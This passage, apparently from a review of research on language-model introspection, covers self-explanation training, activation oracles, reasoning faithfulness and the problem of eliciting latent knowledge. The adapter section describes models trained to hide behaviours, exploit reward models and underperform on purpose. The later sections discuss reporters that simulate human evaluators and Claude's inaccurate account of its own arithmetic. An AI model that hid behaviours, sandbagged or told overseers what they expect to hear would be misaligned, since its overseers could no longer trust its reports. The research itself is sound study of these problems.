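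Atkinson and colleagues came closer to testing reports about a method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B to choose between products, such as washing machines, on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Each character's choices followed hidden weights on five attributes, such as price and noise. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model for the weights and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. The correlation was 0.25 early in training, when the model already chose well, and 0.83 later. The researchers had never trained the model to report the weights, and it couldn't have guessed them from common sense because they were random.

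The researchers then looked for evidence of grounding inside the network. They compared 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported their weights. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained parameters contributed to its choices and to its reports. The two sets of contributions had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Reports relied most on layer 38 in both groups. Choices also relied most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. One possible explanation is that the mechanism that puts preferences into words reads from earlier layers and so misses preferences stored in later ones.

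This is good evidence that a model can accurately report what its choices depend on, and that its reports and choices can share a cause. But the attribute weights it reports don't show how the network combines the attributes. The network could add up the five attributes one at a time, compare the products attribute by attribute, or use many rough rules in parallel, and the model's report would be the same.

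## Training models to describe their own computation

Claude said it had carried a 1 when it had not, and nothing in its training had rewarded it for describing its own method correctly. Some self-descriptions improve even without such a reward. When Atkinson and colleagues fine-tuned all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B to choose products for fictional characters, the model could not accurately report the weights behind its choices. Its reports were much more accurate when training changed only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. This fits the idea that a model can put preferences into words only if it stores them in early enough layers.

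A more direct remedy is to show a model correct descriptions of what happens inside it and train it to produce them.

### Interpretability results as an answer key

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models on questions and answers about a network's internals. They call the network the target and the fine-tuned model the explainer. Training does not change the target. When a model "explains itself" in these experiments, the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the target.

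The researchers got the correct answers by applying standard interpretability methods to the target, so the answers are only as reliable as those methods. They asked three kinds of question:

- What does a feature respond to? The researchers take a direction in the target's residual stream and insert it into the explainer's input, where the list for a word would normally go. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right answer is "city names". The training answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically written feature descriptions.
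- What happens when someone changes an activation? The target reads "Paris is the capital of", but with some activations copied from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the output changes and, if so, to what.
- Which part of the input mattered? The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint, such as "Hint: A". The explainer has to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

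For new features, a language model judged how closely each description matched the one in the database, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most activations have no reference description, so the researchers also had a language model read the explainer's description and predict how active the direction would be on each word of a text. The score is then

100 × corr(actual activity, predicted activity)

averaged over many texts. Training used only features, so whole activations, and differences between two activations, test whether the skill carries over. The target here was Llama-3.1-8B:

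| Explainer | New features (match) | Whole activations (correlation) | Differences (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

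Training nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's score on new features, even though the untrained score counted only the best of five attempts. The explainer's descriptions were sometimes more accurate than the database descriptions used to score them. For a feature that is active on phrases such as "rather than", the database entry was about technical terms, while the explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts. A person examined 100 answers that the judge had scored as zero and found the database at fault in roughly 40.

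For the other two kinds of question, the target was Qwen3-8B. After training, it predicted the result of patching exactly in 64.0% of cases and the effect of removing a hint in 83.4%, compared with 5.0% and 8.9% without training. In only 8.6% of cases did the untrained model predict that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers chose questions so that about half the answers did change.

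### The comparison with a stronger outsider

These scores alone don't establish privileged access. An explainer might learn general regularities that any capable model could learn, such as which words tend to belong to the same feature. So Li and colleagues gave other models the same activations, questions and answers. If this information were all that mattered, the most capable model should do best. But Llama-3.1-70B, which is far larger than the target, described the target's features slightly less well than the target did, and the target's whole activations much less well. On the questions about Qwen, a trained Llama-3.1-8B predicted 54.1% of patching results and 58.1% of hint effects, well below Qwen's own scores.

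The advantage is larger when examples are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the total, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

It is less clear what the advantage consists of. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model from the same family as the target, explained the target as well as the target explained itself. Explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The 70-billion-parameter model scored only 12.6 on whole activations, but 33.8 after the researchers trained a layer to translate between its activations and the target's.

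*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) therefore attributes the self-advantage to the architecture. A model already works in its own representational space, while an unrelated model has to learn to translate from it. This is still privileged access in a weak sense, because the model gets more out of the same evidence than an unrelated model does. But a closely related model has this access too, because its representations are similar.

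The other two tasks also have weaknesses. Qwen still predicted 59.9% of patching results when the researchers trained it without showing it the copied activation, so most of its score did not depend on reading that activation. In the other task, a model can predict what it would answer without the hint by working out that answer, which Singh and colleagues discuss as self-simulation. An outsider can't do this as accurately, but the model can do it by running its procedure, without being able to describe it.

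### Reports that keep up with changed behaviour

Training a model to explain itself also changes how it behaves. If the target explanations describe the model as it was before training, a model that learns them perfectly will describe its old behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model's explanations match its old behaviour or its new behaviour.

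They used Qwen3-8B and three tasks: multiple-choice questions with hints, moral judgements of stories framed in the first or third person, and requests that the model may refuse depending on the user's stated role. The model had to report how its response would change without the hint, framing or role. The researchers worked out the correct reports from the original model, then trained it to minimise

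error on the reports + λ × drift from the original answers

where drift measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved, and λ sets how strongly training resists this.

Retraining still changed the model's behaviour somewhat. In test cases where the original and retrained models' behaviour required different reports, the retrained model's reports matched its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, even though every training label described the original model. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they set λ to zero, behaviour drifted further and the reports matched the original model's behaviour better than the current model's.

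The researchers suspect that coupling requires labels that stay mostly right about the model as it changes. To test this, they regenerated the labels at every training step and made a fixed share of them wrong. Coupling appeared when at least 70% were right, and the reports became inaccurate at 60% or below. However, labels taken from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also produced coupling, though they agreed with Qwen's in only 53% of cases. Training on them lowered the accuracy of Qwen's reports about itself from 88% to 69%. An experiment with different learning rates also counted against the explanation, so other conditions probably matter too.

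Patching experiments give good evidence that the reports share causes with the behaviour they describe. Each request for a report contains the original question, so the researchers could patch the same positions in both prompts and compare the effects. The effects on the answer and the report had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they trained without the penalty on drift.

Guo and colleagues also trained the model to answer questions in an invented nonsense vocabulary, without giving it any reports about those questions. The model then correctly reported how its answers would change in 90.5% of cases, and in 79.8% of cases when the nonsense questions were new to it. A model without the nonsense training predicted these changes no better than chance. The researchers trained and tested each model on one narrow type of question, and they do not claim that the models can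 access all of their internal computation.

Training a model to report its preferences accurately in some areas can improve its reports in others. In a 2025 experiment that Singh and colleagues recount, Plunkett and colleagues gave GPT-4o random preferences of the kind that Atkinson and colleagues later used. Training it on accurate reports in some areas raised the correlation between its reported and actual weights in other areas from 0.54 to 0.74. For preferences it had before the experiment, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71.

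### Adapters that bring out learned behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report habits learned in training. They fine-tuned several hundred versions of a base model, usually Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of the versions, so that each one described its own habit when asked. Finally, they used direct preference optimization to favour accurate reports over invented ones.

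The adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. AuditBench is a set of 56 models that have hidden, worrying behaviours and were trained to deny them. An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool. The researchers also tried the adapter on a Llama model that another team had trained to exploit reward models and hide that it did so, much like Anthropic's Claude variant. The Llama model reported 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal behind them.

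The adapter's main weakness is that it often describes habits from its training when attached to models that don't have them. In one test, it reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models trained to underperform, but also in 15.8% of responses from models with other hidden behaviours.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter draws out an ability that models already have. For Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed list of numbers at a single layer made correct reports 2.4 times as common. Such a small change can hardly contain descriptions of hundreds of habits, so the model probably already contained the information. But reporting a habit of adding spelling errors does not require information about how the model produces them, and the researchers leave open whether the adapter produces introspection in a strict sense.

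### A second model as translator

Another approach trains a second language model to answer questions about the target model's activations, which it receives as input, instead of relying on the target's own reports. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced this method, LatentQA, in 2024. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on more varied tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. In one example, the target had learned to make a user guess the word "tree" without mentioning it, and the oracle identified both the word and the aim of the game.

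An oracle may recover the text that the target read and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared a translator trained with LatentQA to an ordinary copy of the same model that saw only the text, using questions about facts such as a country's currency. With Llama, both got 64% right on average. With Ministral, a model from Mistral, the translator got 61% and the ordinary copy 68%. The researchers could also reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and answer most types of question about as well from the reconstruction.

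They then trained the target on invented facts about invented people. The translator, which had not been trained on these facts, recovered none of them from the target's activations. When they trained the translator on the facts instead, it gave the invented answers in up to 45% of cases, although the target had not been trained on them. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the translator was evidently using facts from its own training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies the same difficulty with reconstructed text and proposes improvements such as giving the oracle activations from several layers and positions.

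A successor method, the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, uses a different kind of training. One copy of the target turns an activation h into a few phrases of English, and a second copy turns the phrases back into an activation ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close as possible to h. The usual score is

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

where m is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

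Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without truthfully describing what it does. For example, a description might say that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is preparing to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score. The method's developers found that deleting true claims about the input text hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they did not test claims about the model's reasoning. The share of invented details didn't fall during training.

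Interventions can test whether a description identifies a state that affects the model's output. When Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit", researchers changed the word to "mouse" in the English description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. The steering result, rather than the reconstruction score, shows that the description had identified a state that influences the rhyme.

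### Repeated findings or first-person knowledge

A translator's descriptions are third-person by design, even when the translator is a copy of the target. The reports of a model trained to describe itself are harder to classify.

These descriptions can be called third-person partly because the answers used in training come from outside the model. Similarly, a patient who repeats what her scan showed has learned something true about her body, but only by trusting her doctor. In experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues, the explainer model describes a frozen original model instead of itself. Training could also teach a model facts about itself that it later recalls. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have reported their preferences this way.

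A causal link between an internal state and a report may not be enough either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large. The rule could be reliable without representing anything as a state of the model. Lindsey requires the model to represent a fact about its own state internally before or while reporting it, so translating the state directly into words does not count. The report "city names" could easily be such a translation.

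However, the source of the training answers doesn't determine the source of later reports. Children learn the word "pain" from adults who see only tears and grazed knees, and then use it for pains that nobody else has noticed. Introspective coupling is the best evidence that models can do something similar. When the training answers differed from the model's behaviour, its reports mostly matched the behaviour, whereas a model that only repeated its training answers would have mostly matched those.

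This supports the first-person reading of reports about behaviour, where the reports need only be grounded in the model's own states. It gives little support to that reading of reports about procedures. Guo and colleagues' models predict what they would answer, which they could do by simulating themselves, but their reports don't describe the steps that lead to the answer.

A stronger test would be whether a model can correctly describe a procedure before researchers recover it. Researchers could train a model on recovered procedures for some tasks, then record its description of how it does a task whose mechanism nobody has examined. A separate team could then work out the mechanism without seeing that description. If the description matched the mechanism, the model could not have been repeating a finding. It could still have guessed well. To help rule that out, the procedure should differ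 from the one in textbooks, and a stronger outside model with the same training and evidence should describe it less accurately.

Researchers could make guessing harder by training two copies of a language model to do the same task by different methods, as Zhong and colleagues did with the clock and pizza algorithms in small transformers. Given the same question, both copies would give the same answer, so a guess based only on the text would be wrong for at least one of them. Nobody appears to have run either test.

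There also appears to be no published attempt to train a model to describe its own arithmetic procedure. Li, Guo and colleagues used questions about features, facts and hints, but not sums. The closest work may be *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on additions of up to six digits, with and without written steps. It treats the answer's digits and the carries as the useful intermediate results. But a model can use its written steps to reach the answer, so they are part of the computation, whereas Claude gave its account of 36 + 59 after answering.

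The main obstacle is probably the supply of correct descriptions to train on. Researchers can find out what a hint does by running the model again without it, so they can produce thousands of labels quickly. Recovering a procedure is much slower, and the existing accounts of addition cover few models. The training examples would also have to cover many different procedures, so that a model could get the descriptions right only by drawing on the procedure it had actually used. If every example described a rough total and an exact last digit, a model could learn to recite that description whatever method it used, just as Claude recited carrying.

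## What follows for learning what a model knows by asking it

The easiest way to find out what a language model knows is to ask it. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from a group that studies open language models, describes the most common way of investigating models as some variation on "ask the model what it thinks". The findings about arithmetic suggest an argument against relying on this approach:

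1. Some abilities run on procedures that the model cannot describe.
2. Methods that rely on self-report return only what a report can carry.
3. What a report leaves out sometimes matters.
4. Therefore asking is not enough in those cases.

The conclusion covers only the cases where all three premises hold. Each premise has exceptions, and these determine how much the argument rules out.

### Steps on the page

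The evidence that models cannot describe their procedures comes mostly from answers they give without writing out steps. For example, Claude answered 95 for 36 + 59 and then described carrying, though it had used a different method. For longer tasks, models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. If a model writes down a carry and then uses it in the next column, readers can see the procedure in the text.

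Niall Dalton tested how much these written steps matter in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. He compared three versions of an Olmo 3 model, saved successively after training on example responses, direct preference optimization, and reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can verify. He gave each version 384 sums of two-, four- or six-digit numbers, once asking only for the answer and once asking for the steps as well. Among sums where both responses finished, writing out the steps raised the final version's accuracy from 86.9% to 93.1%. The differences in the two earlier versions were small enough to be due to chance.

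Dalton also used probes to look for the carries inside the network. At the end of the prompt, they predicted whether a column would receive a carry with 71% to 74% accuracy, averaged over layers, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common answer. He then tried to change the carry, using sums in which this should alter exactly one digit. If a column holds 2 + 4, for example, a carry changes its result from 6 to 7 and leaves the other columns alone. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction worked no better than pushing them in random directions. Distributed alignment search, which Feucht and colleagues used successfully on Llama, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test pairs for the final version and 1.6% for the earliest. Copying activations from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer.

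The written carries had a clearer effect. Dalton blocked the model's attention to chosen passages while it continued a solution. Blocking only the line that adds the carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1 (carry)", did little more damage than blocking a random line. But the line before it usually states the carry too, so he blocked both. The final version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%, compared with 78.6% when he blocked a random pair of lines. This test used at most 51 problems. The blocking also changed digits in other columns and sometimes stopped the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't be the only cause of the drop.

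In another test, Dalton took ten sums that the earliest and final versions both answered correctly without writing out any steps. He gave each version a complete solution that ended in a wrong answer. The earliest version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the final version did so seven times. Written steps can therefore lead the model to give a wrong answer to a sum it would otherwise get right.

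For sums like these, Olmo's written carries reveal more about what its answer depends on than anything Dalton could control inside the network. So the model can describe its overall procedure, but not how it does each step, because it writes that 2 + 4 + 1 is 7 without showing how the network got 7.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Written steps are a good guide only if the answer really depends on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines faithful reasoning as a path

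P → C → A

in which the prompt P influences the answer A through the written reasoning C. Three conditions follow. Changing the reasoning should change the answer, the reasoning should be enough to determine the answer, and it should contain everything in the prompt that affects the answer.

Dalton's blocking experiment tests whether a model needs its reasoning to reach its answer. Researchers have mostly tested whether the reasoning is complete. They add a misleading hint to a question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it, and models often don't. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to write long solutions. The models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports faithfulness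 scores between 39.7% and 89.9% from a later test of 12 open models. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The paper also cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers during reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without lowering accuracy.

The most useful written steps in Dalton's experiment came after reinforcement learning of this kind, so a model's reasoning could become more useful to it and less complete at the same time. But the two results come from different models and measures.

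*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. This fits both sets of results. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it makes many more mistakes on a six-digit sum when it must answer in one pass. The same paper cites work showing that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. Dalton found little sign of this in his sums. Halfway through the reasoning, at most 18.8% of runs had reached a correct answer that they kept at every later check, but he measured this by interrupting the model and asking for an answer, which may have prompted it to output a partial result instead.

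Written reasoning is therefore most informative about long computations that a model can't do without writing out the steps. It is least informative about influences that take no work to follow, such as a hint or a user's apparent preference.

### Asking for answers instead of methods

The limits of self-report matter less when people only need the answer. Someone who wants to know 147 + 255 can ask for the sum, check it with a calculator and ignore how the model got it. The same goes for a capital city or the meaning of a word. People don't expect a doctor to describe how her visual system picks out a fracture on an X-ray before they believe the bone is broken.

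Training can teach models to describe some of their own features and habits, though nobody has shown this for a procedure such as addition. A model's answers can also be evidence of a method it never describes, because different methods produce different mistakes.

Honesty training rewards a model for reporting what it believes, so using it to make reports more complete requires someone to decide which reports to reward. A trainer can check that 402 is the right sum, but to check the statement "I carried the 1", the trainer would need a recovered description of how this model added these numbers. Without one, people rating the model's explanations would probably reward the carrying account because it is clear and mathematically correct, and the training would make the false report more likely.

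### A sum that carrying gets right

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) describes a case where the missing method matters. Mistral-7B and the Gemma 2 models read and write numbers one digit at a time, from left to right. They have to write the hundreds digit of a sum before they have worked out the tens and units, although a carry from those columns may change it.

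Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look ahead by only one column. Let t be the total of the digits in the next column, and let m be the largest carry that column could itself receive, which is 1 when adding two numbers. The estimated carry is then either

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the two values differ, the model picks one at random.

In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13, so the two estimates are ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋, which both equal 1. The hundreds digit is then 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, as in the correct answer, 440.

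For 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, so the estimates are ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 and ⌊10/10⌋ = 1, and the model writes 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit with equal probability. The correct answer is 402, because the units add up to 12 and their carry passes through the tens.

If the model had said "I carried the 1", a user would expect it to get both sums right. Column addition gives the correct answer to 147 + 255, while the recovered heuristic predicts a wrong first digit half the time. The quotation is hypothetical, since Baeumel and colleagues did not ask the models how they add, but Claude gave this account of its own addition.

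The researchers then tested 100 sums of each type. The table gives the percentage of sums for which each model wrote the right first digit.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Tens add up to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 77 | 68 | 94 |
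| Tens add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71 | 75 | 80 |

In the last row, 256 + 142 would be easy for a person who adds by carrying, since no column reaches 10, but it belongs to the hardest type for Mistral and Gemma 2 9B. Someone who believed the carrying explanation and double-checked only the sums with carries would miss these errors.

The heuristic is better at predicting which sums go wrong than how often they do. The sums in the last two rows differ only in their units, so a model that used only the tens could not tell them apart, and its two percentages would add up to about 100 however it guessed. Mistral's add up to 148 and Gemma 2 9B's to 174, so the models must have some information about the units as well. Baeumel and colleagues' probes read the units digit correctly up to 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing.

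Their estimate of the highest possible accuracy needs a similar correction. They treat the 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely, and calculate that one-digit lookahead would get 97.4% of first digits right. But 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so with random digits the figure should be about 95%. Mistral scored 94.0% and Gemma 2 2B scored 92.2%, both consistent with that figure. Gemma 2 9B scored 98.8%, more than a strict one-digit lookahead allows.

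Adding more numbers makes the heuristic less reliable because larger carries are possible. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits add up to 28 and the ones could carry up to 3, so the carry into the hundreds could be 2 or 3. As the number of terms rose, the models' accuracy fell roughly as the heuristic predicts, but with eight or more terms it was lower than predicted.

Llama 3 writes up to three digits in one token, and its 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered every sum whose tens digits add up to 9. With six-digit numbers, the same weakness appeared at the boundary between two tokens. The 70-billion-parameter version wrote the correct thousands digit in 67% of sums where a carry came straight from the hundreds. This fell to 48% when the carry started in the tens and passed through the hundreds, as in 111,382 + 111,634.

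Baeumel and colleagues also found evidence of the mechanism inside Gemma 2 9B, using the patching test that *Modular Arithmetic* applied to carries. On 200 pairs of sums, they replaced the tens circuit's activations with those from a sum in which the tens produce a carry. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8. The earlier study had pointed to a separate mechanism for carries, so the tens circuit's role may differ between models.

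Ordinary testing could have revealed the same errors without any work on the models' internals. But a tester who drew random three-digit sums would see Mistral get about 94% of first digits right and might attribute the errors to occasional slips in carrying. The researchers knew which sums to try because their work with probes had led them to the hypothesis about lookahead.

### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

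People can easily catch wrong digits with a calculator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider what happens when people have no such check. In their example, an AI system operates an imaginary vault to protect a diamond. Part of the system is a predictor, which takes footage from the vault's camera and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show if the system follows that plan. People then choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best.

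Some plans could let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the footage still shows the diamond. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. In this sense it knows that the diamond is gone, although the people watching do not. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report such facts.

Christiano and colleagues' starting point is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply training answers only for plans simple enough for them to follow. At least two kinds of reporter would get all of these right:

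- A direct translator finds the internal variables that represent the diamond's location and puts them into words.
- A human simulator works out what a person who saw the footage would believe and outputs that.

A model trained to report what it knows and a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe, give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when a correct answer matters most. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

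Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They define an answer y to a question about a variable Y as truthful if Y really equals y. It is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every other value y′

where o is what the agent observes and the probabilities come from the agent's own model of the world. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, which may be wrong. For agents that are capable enough and have enough information, honest and truthful answers coincide, so rewarding true answers seems a reasonable way to train honesty.

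Friedl and colleagues prove that this can fail even if every reward during training is correct. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform equally well in training, then training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

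The first result establishes only a risk, and only for training methods that judge agents solely by their behaviour. Developers could try to avoid it by using information from inside the network, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods as a source of feedback. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes another approach, in which developers train the model under evaluators of varying strength, tell it which kind it faces, and then ask it to answer as if for an ideal one. The model would still have to extrapolate to an evaluator it was not trained under.

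#### How far arithmetic is an instance

Claude's account of carrying looks like the output of a human simulator, since it is the explanation a person would expect. But the problem differs from the vault problem in two ways.

The vault question is about the outside world, whereas "How did you add these?" is about the model itself. Christiano and colleagues restrict their clearest cases to questions about something "out there", such as a diamond, and avoid questions about what the system is trying to do.

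A direct translator can also only report what the model represents. The predictor has to represent the tampering to predict the footage, but Claude may have no record of having estimated the total. If it has any belief about its method, it may believe that it carries digits. Its report would then be false but still honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition. Honesty training could not correct this, because the model would already be giving its best guess.

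When a model gets a sum wrong, its activations can still contain information about the correct answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested Gemma 2 2B on 800 three-digit sums, chosen so that the model got half of them wrong. They trained probes on the activations at the equals sign to recover the first digit of the correct answer, and in the last layers the probes succeeded more than 90% of the time. Other probes predicted whether the model's answer would be right, also with over 90% accuracy.

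A probe given both numbers could learn to add them itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes at that depth could not recover the sum, so the later layers must have contributed something. They concluded that the network holds partial, noisy information about the right answer and that the probes refine it. They do not claim that the network stores a clean copy of the answer.

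The lookahead result suggests another reason for caution. Gemma 2 2B makes most of its mistakes on the first digit when the tens add up to 9, so a probe that recognised those sums could predict many errors without any information about the correct answer. Even so, as with the vault, the activations contain more information about a fact than the output conveys. The vault's difficulty is absent here because anyone can check a sum, so arithmetic is useful for testing elicitation methods before researchers apply them to questions they cannot check.

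### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it depends on | What it can reveal | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | The model holds the information in a form it can report | Facts, predictions and stated reasons on any topic, within seconds | The answer is what people usually write |
| Consistency checks | False answers contradict each other | Guesses and improvised accounts | A false account can be consistent |
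| Honesty training | Someone can check the reports that earn rewards | What the model believes, if honesty carries over to unchecked questions | The model learns what the checker would believe |
| Written reasoning | The task is too long to do without writing | Intermediate results and mistakes in them | It omits influences, or continues after the answer is settled |
| Probes | Labelled examples of the information sought | Whether the information is present, even if the output is wrong | The network may not use it, or the probe may supply part of it |
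| Circuit analysis | Interpretable parts and well-chosen interventions | The steps behind an answer, and so where it is likely to fail | It is slow and incomplete, and covers few inputs |

Consistency checks work better if the person running them knows something about the mechanism. Suppose a model gives 302 for 147 + 255. Swapping the two numbers may not expose the error, because the tens still add up to 9, and a model that always guesses "no carry" in that case will give 302 again. Asking for 150 + 252 is a much better check. The total is the same, but the tens add up to 10, so a model that looks only one digit ahead gets the carry right. It should answer 402, contradicting its first answer. Checking whether a model describes its method consistently is weaker than either, since it could describe carrying every time.

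Christiano and colleagues considered comparing a reporter's answers across many situations for the same purpose. If it reports tampering only when people could have noticed it, that pattern might show that its answers can't be trusted. But a reporter trained against such checks could learn to pass them. They suspect there is always a way to pass without answering truthfully, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to establish the truth.

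Probes need labels, which are hard to get for facts that people can't observe. One solution is to train a probe where the truth is known and apply it elsewhere. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes what this requires, using models that answer truthfully or untruthfully depending on a persona in the prompt. The probe must be able to read the truthful persona's knowledge from the activations even when the untruthful persona is answering, which is when the probe is needed. It will fail then if the model represents that knowledge only when the truthful persona is present.

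### The cost of looking inside

Circuit analysis can reveal a method that a model does not report, but it cannot generally replace asking the model. If analyzing 50 words takes three hours, in line with Anthropic's experience, a 500-word solution would take about 30 hours, assuming effort grows in proportion to length. The effort would probably grow faster, because later words can depend on any earlier ones. Attribution graphs also explain only a minority of prompts well.

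A model will always give some answer to a question, but a search for a mechanism can find nothing. Dalton searched under unusually good conditions, since he knew which quantity to look for, could calculate its correct value for every sum, and had a probe that could partly read it. He still couldn't change the carry reliably. He points out that the computation may be spread over many tokens and layers or stored in a form that his methods don't fit, or that he may have intervened in the wrong places. In any of these cases, Olmo could still have a carry mechanism, so his negative result is weak evidence about how it adds.

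Dalton also doubts that models use the addition circuits others have found. He argues that nobody has found a circuit that changes a digit correctly, updates the resulting carry and leaves the rest of the sum intact, and that most studies avoid carries. Baeumel and colleagues' intervention in Gemma 2 9B partly answers this objection, since changing the tens circuit changed the hundreds digit as a carry should.

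Even if the method were fast, researchers would still need to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of Christiano and colleagues' work, describes learning this mapping as the core problem. A predictor might have no variable for "the diamond is in the vault" and instead represent what occupies each point in the room. Translating that is manageable, but a more capable system could use concepts that people lack. Researchers name features by looking at when they are active, so they can name only concepts they recognise.

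This work is easier to justify if researchers don't have to repeat it for every question. Once they know that Mistral is unreliable when a column adds up to 9, they can flag the sums at risk from the digits alone, without looking at its activations. They can then send those sums to a calculator or ask the model to write out its steps. The same approach could work for self-reports. Researchers could recover the method for a sample of tasks, compare it with the model's description, and use the mismatches to decide which kinds of report to trust. The result would hold only for similar tasks and for that version of the model.
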